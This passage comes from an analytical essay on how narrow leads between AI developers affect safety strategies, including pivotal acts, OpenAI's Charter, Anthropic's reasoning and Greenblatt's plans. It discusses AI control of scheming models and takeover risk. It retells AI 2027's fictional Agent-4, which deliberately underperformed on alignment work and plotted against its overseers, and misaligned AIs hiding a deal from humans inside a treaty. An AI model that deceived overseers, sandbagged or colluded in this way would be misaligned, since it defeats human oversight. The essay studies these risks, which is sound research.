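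A developer can shorten $T_{\text{safe}}$ by doing more of the safety work before it builds AGI. MIRI's research had this aim, since MIRI wanted developers to choose designs that they could understand before they built AGI. The plan could work with a narrow lead if the safety problem were mostly solved beforehand, but rivals could then use the same solution, if they were willing to, and the world would have less need of a pivotal act.

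### Several projects at once

When several projects are close together, more than one may be able to act. Suppose each of three projects has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe enough and using it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one project does this is 49 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, because the projects use similar methods and would miss some of the same problems. It would still be higher than for a single project, and each project would have less time to check its system.

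Each project also has to fear what the others will do. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten commentary on a fast-takeoff scenario, Scott Alexander compares this to the early nuclear age. A country that hears its enemy will have nuclear weapons next year can surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the enemy's programme. A country that already has them can attack while it is safe or lose its advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union in 1947. Alexander thinks superintelligence would create the same temptation to attack first, and would tempt decent people more because they might be able to overthrow a hostile government without bloodshed.

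The United States had the only nuclear weapons in the world for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union. This is some reassurance for rivals who fear a pivotal act, but a problem for anyone who relies on one, because a project may gain a decisive advantage and then decide not to use it.

A pivotal act has to stop every project that is close, including any the leader doesn't know about. Yudkowsky points out that a project that stopped only Facebook's AI lab might lose to an open-source group a year later. Stopping every close rival takes a more powerful, and so more dangerous, system than stopping one. The rivals may also have their own AI by then, perhaps nearly as good as the leader's, and could use it to defend themselves. A narrow lead therefore leaves less time for the act and probably makes it take longer.

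Most of the plan fails without a sufficient lead. Two careful, equally advanced companies could act together, and their lead would be their distance ahead of the third company. For Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026, that lead would have been 4.4 months, still far less than 13.

### Can a fast takeoff rescue a narrow lead?

Defenders of the idea can reply that a lead of a few weeks might become decisive during takeoff. Suppose AI does all the research, and each developer's total progress doubles every month. The leader has 2 units of progress when its rival has 1, so it is one month ahead. Six months later, the leader has 128 units and the rival has 64. The rival is still one month behind, but the gap in capability has grown from 1 unit to 64.

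The table shows this case and three variations, all with invented numbers. In each, the leader starts with 2 units and the rival with 1.

| What happens | Leader after 6 months | Rival after 6 months | Lead at the start | Lead after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both double monthly and nothing leaks | 128 | 64 | 1 month | 1 month |
| The rival has fewer chips and doubles every 1.5 months | 128 | 16 | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
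| Both double monthly, but leaks close a quarter of the gap each month | 128 | 117 | 1 month | 4 days |
| The rival steals the leader's model at the end | 128 | 128 | 1 month | 0 |

With monthly leaks, the gap in capability grows from 1 unit to 11 while the lead shrinks from a month to four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a mistake about this distinction between capability gaps and leads in time, and later corrected it. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one project could pull decisively ahead even if AI progress sped up gradually. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates his argument that a 30-year technological lead was probably decisive during the Industrial Revolution, so if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be decisive. Companies often have leads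 of that length, and he had thought that one could keep its lead for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

Kokotajlo had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. He compared two developers who keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it's as though the cars get most of their acceleration from a strong wind that pushes both equally. The distance still grows a little, but the time between them becomes much shorter. Kokotajlo concluded that when progress is spread across many developers, a decisive advantage is much less likely than he had thought.

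He did not rule one out. He thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. By his proportional rule, a one-month lead would be decisive if progress were about 360 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, since 30 years is 360 months. That is well beyond the range he considered, though an extreme takeoff might be that fast.

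Computing power probably matters most in whether the gap grows or closes, because once AI does the research, a company's chips limit how many AI researchers it can run. A company with many more chips should pull away from the others, as in the table's second case. This is more likely between American and Chinese companies than between the top American ones. The leader may also attract more investment and talent, or lobby for rules that hold its competitors back. But a company that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up the income from selling them, and a rival that does sell may overtake it.

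Leaks may matter less in a short takeoff. Researchers take months to change jobs and outsiders take time to learn from a paper, so much of the knowledge would arrive too late to help rivals. A reader made roughly this argument to Kokotajlo, who agreed that the slowness of leaks would help the leader but wasn't sure it would help enough. Theft would still be quick, though, and a thief would gain more from copying the leader's model as it improved.

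Nobody has data from a real takeoff, and recent estimates of how long one would take vary widely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think AI systems that do AI research might produce substantially superhuman AI in anything from months to a few years. They cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If takeoff lasted a year and the lead were two months, the rival would begin its own takeoff two months into the leader's, and both would be running increasingly dangerous systems for the remaining ten months.

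A fast takeoff helps the leader overpower its rivals more than it helps the leader make its own system safe. In the table's first case, the leader has a huge advantage in capability after six months, but its rival is still only one month from reaching the same level. With a two-month lead and an act that takes one month, the leader would need its AI to help it do 12 months of safety research in one month, and it would have to rely on that research before it knew whether it could trust the AI. Some parts of the act, such as building or moving physical equipment, would probably speed up less than the research.

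### Critch's objection

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that even planning a pivotal act does harm. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first project is safe but the world lets the others continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the first project should therefore plan to shut down the others by force.

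One of his reasons is that such plans would leak, because people leave companies and talk. Rivals would then learn that the leader was prepared to attack their property. They would fear for their physical safety, because an attack on their hardware might go wrong and injure them. They would also see the race as winner-takes-all and take more risks to avoid losing.

Armstrong's model shows how planning a pivotal act could reduce safety. A company would presumably feel more enmity towards a rival that meant to shut it down. If the gap in capability is 0.1 and this fear doubles enmity from 0.25 to 0.5, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2. This might happen even if the leader didn't intend a pivotal act, as long as its rivals believed it did.

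Critch expects trouble inside the company as well. It would have to hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world, and they would struggle to work with outsiders. As the company grew, they would distrust each other too. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or defend themselves. A narrow lead would make all of these problems worse.

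Critch would rather persuade people outside the company. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who did not believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate AI. This plan depends on convincing evidence appearing early enough for governments to act on it, not on a lead over other developers. Critch does think humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI escapes onto the internet, but he thinks AI companies should not be the ones to do it.

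Several readers answered that Critch was too optimistic about governments. People who favour pivotal acts generally expect that they couldn't convince the United Nations, or anyone else with the power to stop AI development, to do so, and one reader objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. On this view, their conclusion that one company must act alone isn't a logical error. They may agree that acting alone would probably fail, but think regulation is even less likely to work. Another reader said that a realistic plan would need both political influence and powerful technology, and that a project with less of one would need more of the other.

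A different reader asked why anyone had to shut down the other projects at all. A safe leading project could instead help people defend themselves, for instance by making vaccines against new viruses, or deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. But the reader then noted that safety work takes time and money, so less careful projects might overtake the safe one. Defence therefore seems to need a lead too, though perhaps a smaller one, because the leader wouldn't have to stop everyone at once.

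Critch developed his alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggesting that many people and institutions could together change humanity's course through a series of smaller steps. This would require more coordination but involve less extreme risk. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky complained that Critch had not found a route that avoided politically unthinkable steps. According to one participant's summary, Yudkowsky thought Critch's example, an "AI immune system", also relied on such steps.

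This argument is mostly about politics. Critch seems right about how rivals would react, and his critics largely did not challenge him on it. If governments can't act in time, that does not mean a pivotal act would work, since a company with a narrow lead would still fail the timing condition. The pessimists give better reasons to doubt regulation than to trust a company to act alone.

### From pivotal acts to an international halt

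MIRI itself turned towards governments in 2023, when it made policy one of its main objectives. It did so because the release of ChatGPT had made officials more willing to discuss extinction risk, and governments now seemed more likely to act. In 2025 its technical governance team proposed an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join. It would ban any training run using more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. DeepSeek trained R1 with about four times that amount. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check how their owners used them. It would also ban research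 that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect.

Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that if powerful actors agreed not to build dangerous AI, they would only delay it unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. Scher and colleagues try to control both, so their ban on research matters as well as their controls on chips.

They want a halt mainly because they believe that nobody knows how to align superintelligence and that developers are not on track to find out in time. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. They also cite short leads, but a company with a ten-year lead would not remove their main concern unless it used those years to solve alignment.

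Scher and colleagues argue that the halt has to be global because developers elsewhere would otherwise catch up. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country's developers would probably catch up in a couple of years. Catching up would bring these developers only to today's frontier, and Scher and colleagues do not know how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

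The agreement would do some of what a pivotal act is supposed to do by preventing others from building dangerous AI, if necessary by disrupting their projects. States would do this openly under agreed rules, which is closer to Critch's view of who should have such powers. No company or country would need to be ahead, and the United States would give up its lead.

The proposal also depends on governments acting soon. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. The longer governments wait, the more likely it becomes that AI research will speed itself up or chips will spread too widely for anyone to track.

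## The responsible first developer: OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's founding argument

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a less drastic plan than a pivotal act. Their founders expected somebody to build AGI whatever they did, and they thought the world would be safer if a responsible developer reached it first, or at least among the first, so that less careful companies did not decide how it was developed.

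A company that is clearly first has time for precautions, as long as they take no longer than its lead over its nearest rival. A company that is only among the first doesn't have that time, but it has strong models to study, and its rivals and lawmakers may follow its example or advice. It doesn't need a lead for this, but it must stay close enough to the front that others listen to it. The two aims are easy to confuse because both require building frontier models.

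### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that the text had not changed since at least March 2019. In the Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence AGI's effect on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

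OpenAI also planned for the possibility that another developer would build AGI first. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements but said the promise might take effect if, for example, the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

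The Charter's commitment to stop competing with a careful project and help it instead makes sense if that project is visibly ahead. Suppose the project is one year from AGI, OpenAI is two years away and a careless company is three years away. If OpenAI keeps racing, the leader has a year to spare. If OpenAI stops, the leader has two years and can use OpenAI's researchers and chips for safety work. In Armstrong's model, this would have much the same effect as a merger between the two leading teams.

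Suppose that OpenAI and three other careful companies are all about two years from AGI and within two months of each other. All three rivals might meet the example condition at once, and the Charter gives OpenAI no way to choose between them. OpenAI might also expect to finish first, in which case the promise wouldn't apply.

Nobody can forecast AGI precisely enough to settle this. The leading model on Epoch AI's index has changed about every seven weeks, or some 15 times in two years at that rate. OpenAI could give its researchers and chips to a company that lost the lead a month later. Stopping would also achieve less, because the other two companies would still be within two months of the one OpenAI chose to help.

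It wouldn't help much if every company made the same promise, because they would still have to agree on who was ahead and who counted as safety-conscious, and each has reasons to choose itself. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably find it especially hard to agree. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, a republished Reuters story from June 2026, describes a feud between their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. When India's prime minister asked the executives on stage at an AI summit to join hands, the two men, who were standing side by side, refused.

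The promise therefore only works if a careful rival has a clear lead over OpenAI and, with OpenAI's help, is far enough ahead of everyone else to use the extra time. If the leading companies are level, only a general willingness to cooperate remains.

### Whether the promise still stands

The promise was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, after a major change in the company's structure. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission.

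Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. It quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter one of the key concessions. But it concedes that the promise is not legally binding, because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

Even the duty to publish may be weaker than it looks. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, but this requirement doesn't cover edits to the Charter.

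Other parts of the agreement might make the promise easier to keep. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. They could therefore stand aside for a rival even if investors lost money, but only if they treated this as a safety decision. Selling the company's main assets to the rival would also require the nonprofit's approval, but the nonprofit is not very independent of the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

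OpenAI's leadership now describes cooperation differently. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles for the company and does not mention the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it goes further. This kind of cooperation suits a close race better, because nobody has to work out who is ahead or give up their own project. But Altman doesn't say what would trigger the collaboration, and he doesn't promise that OpenAI will stop competing.

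OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise. It came closest to doing something similar in November 2023, when its board, after firing Altman, discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Amodei in charge. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports testimony by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, that Anthropic was at first excited by the idea. Another former executive testified that the board considered it only "extremely briefly".

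The directors were looking for a way out of a leadership crisis, and the Charter's condition would not have been met anyway, since GPT-4 was still ahead of every rival's model. But the episode suggests a practical problem with the promise. Daily Sabah reports that news of the proposal infuriated many OpenAI employees, and OpenAI can't give a rival much assistance if its own researchers refuse to work with that rival.

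*Not For Private Gain* argues that OpenAI's mission might in some circumstances require it not to compete. It discusses the Charter's promise to assist a rival but does not name one that OpenAI should assist now.

### Anthropic's case for building frontier models

Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020, when he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. They were concerned about safety, though To Vima reports that they had also fallen out with OpenAI over power and credit.

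In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic's main reason for building frontier models is to do safety research on them. It expects some of the most serious safety problems to appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers who can only use much weaker systems may miss them. It also expects some safety methods to work only on large models. Anthropic admits that this creates a dilemma, because building such models could speed up the race it is worried about.

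This argument requires access to models near the frontier, but not a lead. Anthropic doesn't say how far behind the frontier a developer can be before the argument fails. The argument has probably weakened since 2023, because open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only about four to seven months. An independent group with enough chips can study those models in detail without building its own. It still can't study the newest systems or watch a frontier company train them, so Anthropic keeps some advantage.

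Anthropic also argues that another developer would take its place if it withdrew. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it calls its strategy a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company reasons, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This reasoning could justify either trying to be clearly first or only staying close to the leader.

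According to a 2023 TechCrunch report, an Anthropic fundraising document predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. By September 2026 this hadn't happened, and several companies were still only months behind the leader.

### The race to the top

Amodei's argument for influence, which he calls a "race to the top", does not depend on Anthropic pulling ahead. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that Anthropic tries to pressure other companies to behave well by setting an example. A company that adopts a good safety practice may become more attractive to customers and researchers, so its rivals copy the practice to remove that advantage. Every company is then safer, and the first has to find another improvement to stand out again.

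Amodei's example was interpretability, research into what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Anthropic invested in it early, when it had little commercial use, and other companies later expanded their own work on it.

A race to the top works only if outsiders notice and reward a developer's safety practices, and if those practices don't take too much time. If two companies are a month apart, they can both publish a safety report that takes a week to write. But if one of them delays each model for three months of extra testing, the other would have to accept the same delay to copy it, and may prefer to take first place. With a narrow lead, a race to the top is therefore still possible, but probably only for precautions that take little time.

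Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, discusses the same strategy in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023) and related essays. (His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president.) He lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" among the main ways to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Such a project could test its own systems for signs of danger and warn the world if it found any. It could use its AI for safety research and its reputation to argue for regulation. It could also buy competitors, or offer them a share of its profits in return for some control over what they release.

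Karnofsky thought that a dominant company could do a great deal in these ways, and that one of several leading companies could still do much of it. His view seems right for warnings and regulation, because governments may listen to any company with direct experience of frontier models. It is less convincing for deals with competitors. A company level with the leader has little reason to sell itself or give up control, especially if it expects to be ahead next month.

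He also recognised that success and caution conflict. A company has to compete hard for money, chips and staff to stay near the front, while most of the actions on his list do little for its profits. It has to be cautious enough to differ from its competitors without losing the position that was supposed to make its caution useful.

### Does another developer make things worse?

Critics object that a careful new company is still a new competitor. As in Armstrong's model, it can narrow the lead and leave less room for precautions, even if it joined the race to make AI safer.

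If Anthropic had not existed and nothing else had changed, OpenAI would have been nearly four months ahead of its nearest rival, Moonshot, in the September 2026 scores.

The launch of ChatGPT is stronger evidence, because it shows a company changing its plans. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. In mid-November, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. They released ChatGPT about two weeks later, according to four people who spoke to Reuters. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, so fear of Anthropic may have brought the launch forward by three or four months.

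Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back did not prevent this, because the rumour of a competing product was enough to cause it. Each company later responded to the other's progress. In late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models after he saw OpenAI's early success with them. Daily Sabah reports that OpenAI put more resources into its own coding tool after Anthropic's improved sharply a year later.

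Anthropic's defenders can reply that OpenAI was already building a chatbot, and that a few months' acceleration is worth accepting if the frontier might otherwise lack a careful company. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how the race ends.

Suppose two careless companies are racing, and the winner's AI would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A careful newcomer's AI would have a 20 per cent chance. If all three are equally likely to win and only the winner's AI matters, the newcomer lowers the overall risk from 50 to 40 per cent. It raises the overall risk only if the extra competition pushes the risk from each of the others above 65 per cent.

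With narrow leads, however, all three may build dangerous systems within months of each other. If each can cause a disaster independently, the two careless companies already create a 75 per cent risk, and the newcomer raises it to 80 per cent. Its own care doesn't make the other systems safer. To offset the risk it adds, its influence has to bring the risk from each of the other two below about 44 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the case for a careful company that isn't clearly ahead depends so heavily on whether others copy it or its research makes their systems safer.

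### What rivals copied

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, in which companies state which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what precautions those capabilities would require. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks. In 2025, a California law that Anthropic had publicly supported made frameworks mandatory for large developers.

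Anthropic shares the credit with the testing organisation now called METR, which had also been developing the idea, and with the British government, which had asked companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Still, Anthropic influenced this issue well before it had the highest-scoring model.

Rivals have followed such practices less consistently when releasing models. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without the kind of safety report that OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish, and didn't release one until the next month. Anthropic itself has found its most demanding commitments hard to keep in a close race. In 2026, it made its promise to pause development conditional on having a significant lead.

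A dispute with the Pentagon that year tested whether a careful company could keep limits its customer disliked. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it thought existing law left loopholes. For example, Amodei said the government could legally buy commercial data about Americans and analyse it with AI. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI took the contract within hours.

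The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* reports that OpenAI publicly ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. But OpenAI also accepted the "all lawful use" wording that Anthropic had rejected, and relied on technical safeguards to enforce the limits.

Users rewarded Anthropic for refusing, and Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Under pressure, OpenAI published details of the contract. Altman admitted in a post, quoted in DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*, that the company should not have rushed the deal, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

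Public pressure therefore worked roughly as Amodei's argument predicts, without Anthropic needing a lead. But Anthropic did need a lead to influence the Pentagon, which could switch to a company with similar models. If OpenAI's models had been a year behind, the Pentagon would have given up much more by switching, and Anthropic would have had a stronger negotiating position.

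## Spending a lead on safety work: from Karnofsky's scenario to Greenblatt's Plan C

A company that is clearly ahead can spend its lead by slowing the work that makes its AI more capable and using the time for safety work while its rivals close the gap. It doesn't have to stop anyone else, as it would in a pivotal act, so it can make do with less powerful AI.

In the usual version, the company first builds AI that can do much of AI research by itself. It then stops or slows the training of more capable systems and moves its staff, chips and AI labour to alignment research. It returns to capability work before a rival overtakes it, ideally with systems it has reason to trust.

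### Karnofsky's Magma

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, worked through an early version of this idea with a fictional leading company called Magma. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky assumed Magma would then have between six months and two years to take special precautions before there was much chance of anyone else deploying such a system.

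Magma therefore needs a lead over every other developer, but it has until one of them uses its own system, which may be some time after that system is built. Magma would gain two extra months if a careful rival tested its model for that long before using it, but none if a careless rival used its model immediately.

Karnofsky describes Magma's problem as a choice between two risks. If Magma uses its AI to make money or cure cancer, the AI may turn out to be misaligned and take control. If it holds back, someone less careful may deploy a similar system. Waiting longer should reduce the first risk but increase the second.

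Magma would spend much of its time checking what it had taught its AI. Karnofsky assumed people would train the system by rewarding work that looked good to them, which could also teach it to deceive them. So Magma would break hard tasks into pieces people could check, have AI systems look for faults in each other's reasoning, and try to read a model's internal states. It would also look for security holes that a misaligned AI could use to escape. Karnofsky hoped AI systems would eventually do much of the work of aligning their more powerful successors.

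Magma could also use its AI to gain time, by fixing software flaws that a dangerous system might exploit or helping governments check whether other developers were keeping to an agreement. This might delay the danger long enough for Magma to build a more powerful system that was still safe, and that system could then gain more time in the same way. But Magma's safe systems, together with its people and resources, would have to be at least as powerful as the less safe systems that others deployed. With a narrow lead, that might be true for only a few weeks.

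Karnofsky wrote about a single company for convenience and said he would give several companies largely the same advice. That seems right for the safety methods but not for the schedule, because if two companies are tied, neither can count on having six months to run the tests. His companion piece on when and how Magma should use its systems, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, assumes the same lead.

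Later plans assumed a smaller lead or less time. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* borrows the name Magma for a company that in early 2025 is merely within a few months of the frontier. It assumes that vastly superhuman AI might arrive within a year of AI research being automated. *What's the short timeline plan?*, by a member of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, considers the possibility that AI could replace a top researcher by 2027 and says too few detailed plans for this are public.

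### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, asks how much time people with power would be willing to provide for safety. He sets out a plan for each level of political will, including a fifth, Plan E, for when there is almost none.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they do with it |
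|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and keep takeoff slow and controlled |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Make a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months, from its own lead | Work on misalignment, then make a quick and perhaps makeshift handoff to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of the AI and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
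| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create more political will |

In a handoff, a company lets AI systems take over managing further AI development. The company must then trust those systems to build safe successors, because its staff can no longer follow the work closely enough to correct it.

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk that AI takes over run from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgments and are not based on experiments. Someone who thought alignment was easy would probably give the plans more similar estimates, since extra time would matter less. Someone who thought alignment would take decades might see little difference between nine extra months and no extra time.

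Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, even though Plan A is the safest, because he considers how likely each level of political will is as well as how dangerous each plan would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 40 per cent chance that a small team will have to manage with Plan D and a 5 per cent chance that governments will adopt Plan A. Work that cut the risk under Plan D by ten percentage points would lower the overall risk by four points, while the same improvement to Plan A would lower it by half a point. Work that made Plan A more likely could lower the risk by much more, so the conclusion depends on how hard governments are to persuade. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a more ambitious scenario, in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence until 2040.

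In Plan C, a company uses its own lead for safety work. The plan requires a lead of two to nine months over the nearest rival. OpenAI's lead of six weeks to four months in the first half of 2026 would sometimes have been long enough.

### When to stop and when to hand over

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft of how a company should carry out Plan C. In Plan C, the company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its American or foreign rivals. Its leaders are willing to make large sacrifices to slow down for several months, but they lean towards going ahead and would accept a large risk of AI takeover to improve their chances of winning.

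At first the company only prepares. Once AI speeds up its research labour about threefold, the company starts to use AI heavily for safety work while it continues to build more capable systems. From then on, it must worry that an AI might be scheming, which means hiding its real aims to pass tests. So it relies on control, which is monitoring and restrictions intended to prevent serious harm even if the AI is misaligned.

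The company pauses when its AI is capable enough to automate both AI research and further safety work if it can be trusted. The company uses the pause to find out whether the AI is trustworthy and to fix any problems it finds, then hands the work over to the AI.

A company would pause this late because a month of lead produces more safety research when the AI is better. If AI triples the speed of that research, a one-month pause produces the equivalent of three months of human work. At 20 times the speed, it produces the equivalent of 20 months. Pausing late also lets the company study systems closer to the dangerous ones.

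This works only if the company can keep its AI under control until the pause begins. The argument depends on the risk before that point being fairly low compared with the risk afterwards, though the draft doesn't say so. If control might fail sooner, the obvious answer is to stop sooner, but under the draft plan the company would probably accept some risk of losing control early to leave more time for the handoff. A company with a large lead could stop at both points, so the company would be taking this risk partly because its lead is narrow.

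The company shouldn't use up its whole lead during the pause. The AI systems that take over will face the same race and will also need time to test their successors. If the company hands over on the day a rival catches up, those systems will have to either be careless or fall behind.

Those AI systems also have to deal with the rivals. If the company has found an alignment method that is easy to adopt, it can give the method away, and even careless developers may use it. But they may refuse a burdensome one, and the leader must then stay ahead of them all, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage their projects. Sabotage would be close to a pivotal act, so a company that starts with Plan C may only have postponed the need for one.

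The plan comes with a warning that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even for a company that follows it. In practice, companies will probably do worse. They may increase capability too fast and never make a deliberate handoff, because their staff will gradually lose track of what the AI is doing.

### The slowdown in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues describe a company that spends its lead and needs the government to get it back. They wrote two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down. They wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control. They prefer the decision to slow down but do not recommend the rest of that ending.

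The fictional American company, OpenBrain, begins three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In mid-2026 its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's latest model in less than two hours. By the autumn DeepCent is two months behind.

By then, OpenBrain relies on a model called Agent-4 for much of its research, and the company's safety team suspects that the model is working against them. When the team adds random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly. This evidence is circumstantial. After a leak to the press, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down.

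The company locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They ask isolated older copies of the model the same questions, and the copies contradict one another. These contradictions give the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. It then trains a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in English so that people can read its thoughts. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without being noticed. It makes AI research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

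By December the lead is gone. OpenBrain can regain it only because the president has used the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share. In January it produces Safer-2, which is aligned and readable. In February its next model makes research 200 times faster, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's model, so OpenBrain is slightly ahead again.

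Even in this hopeful ending, a two-month lead is too short. The slowdown starts in October, the lead is gone by December, and the aligned model arrives in January. No company could force the merger either. In Greenblatt's terms, OpenBrain starts with Plan C and within weeks needs something closer to Plan B.

OpenBrain's caution doesn't make its rival safer. DeepCent suspects its own model is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix that fails. When OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, some of its researchers beg for more time to check the system but don't get it because DeepCent is so close. The two companies' AI systems later make a deal, hidden inside a treaty between the United States and China, that gives DeepCent's misaligned AI a share of the resources in space.

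The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it is still fiction. Nobody knows whether several dozen researchers could expose a deceptive AI in a few weeks, or whether a model that reasons in English would be so easy to align. If either task is harder than it is in the story, the company would need a longer lead than the story suggests.

### A budget for the lead

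A company can't spend every month of its lead. It may lose some of it to theft, or because a rival advances faster than expected, and it has to keep some in reserve for the period after it resumes. If $L$ is the lead, $x$ the time it loses and $r$ the reserve, the time left for a full pause is

$$T=L-x-r.$$

Suppose a company has a six-month lead, loses a month and a half of it and keeps one month in reserve. It can then pause for three and a half months. The gap between the two best released models in September 2026 was about 1.7 months. With a lead that small, the same deductions would leave the company nearly a month short. If it lost none of its lead and still kept the month in reserve, it could pause for 0.7 months, or about three weeks.

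The last two rows of the table show how many months of human-speed research would fit into the pause if AI worked 20 times as fast as people, the figure for Safer-1.

| | Six-month lead | 1.7-month lead | 1.7-month lead, no losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Lost to theft or a rival's advance | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Reserve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Left for a pause** | **3.5** | **none** | **0.7** |
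| Research done if AI does everything | 70 | none | 14 |
| Research done if people must do a tenth | 24 | none | 5 |

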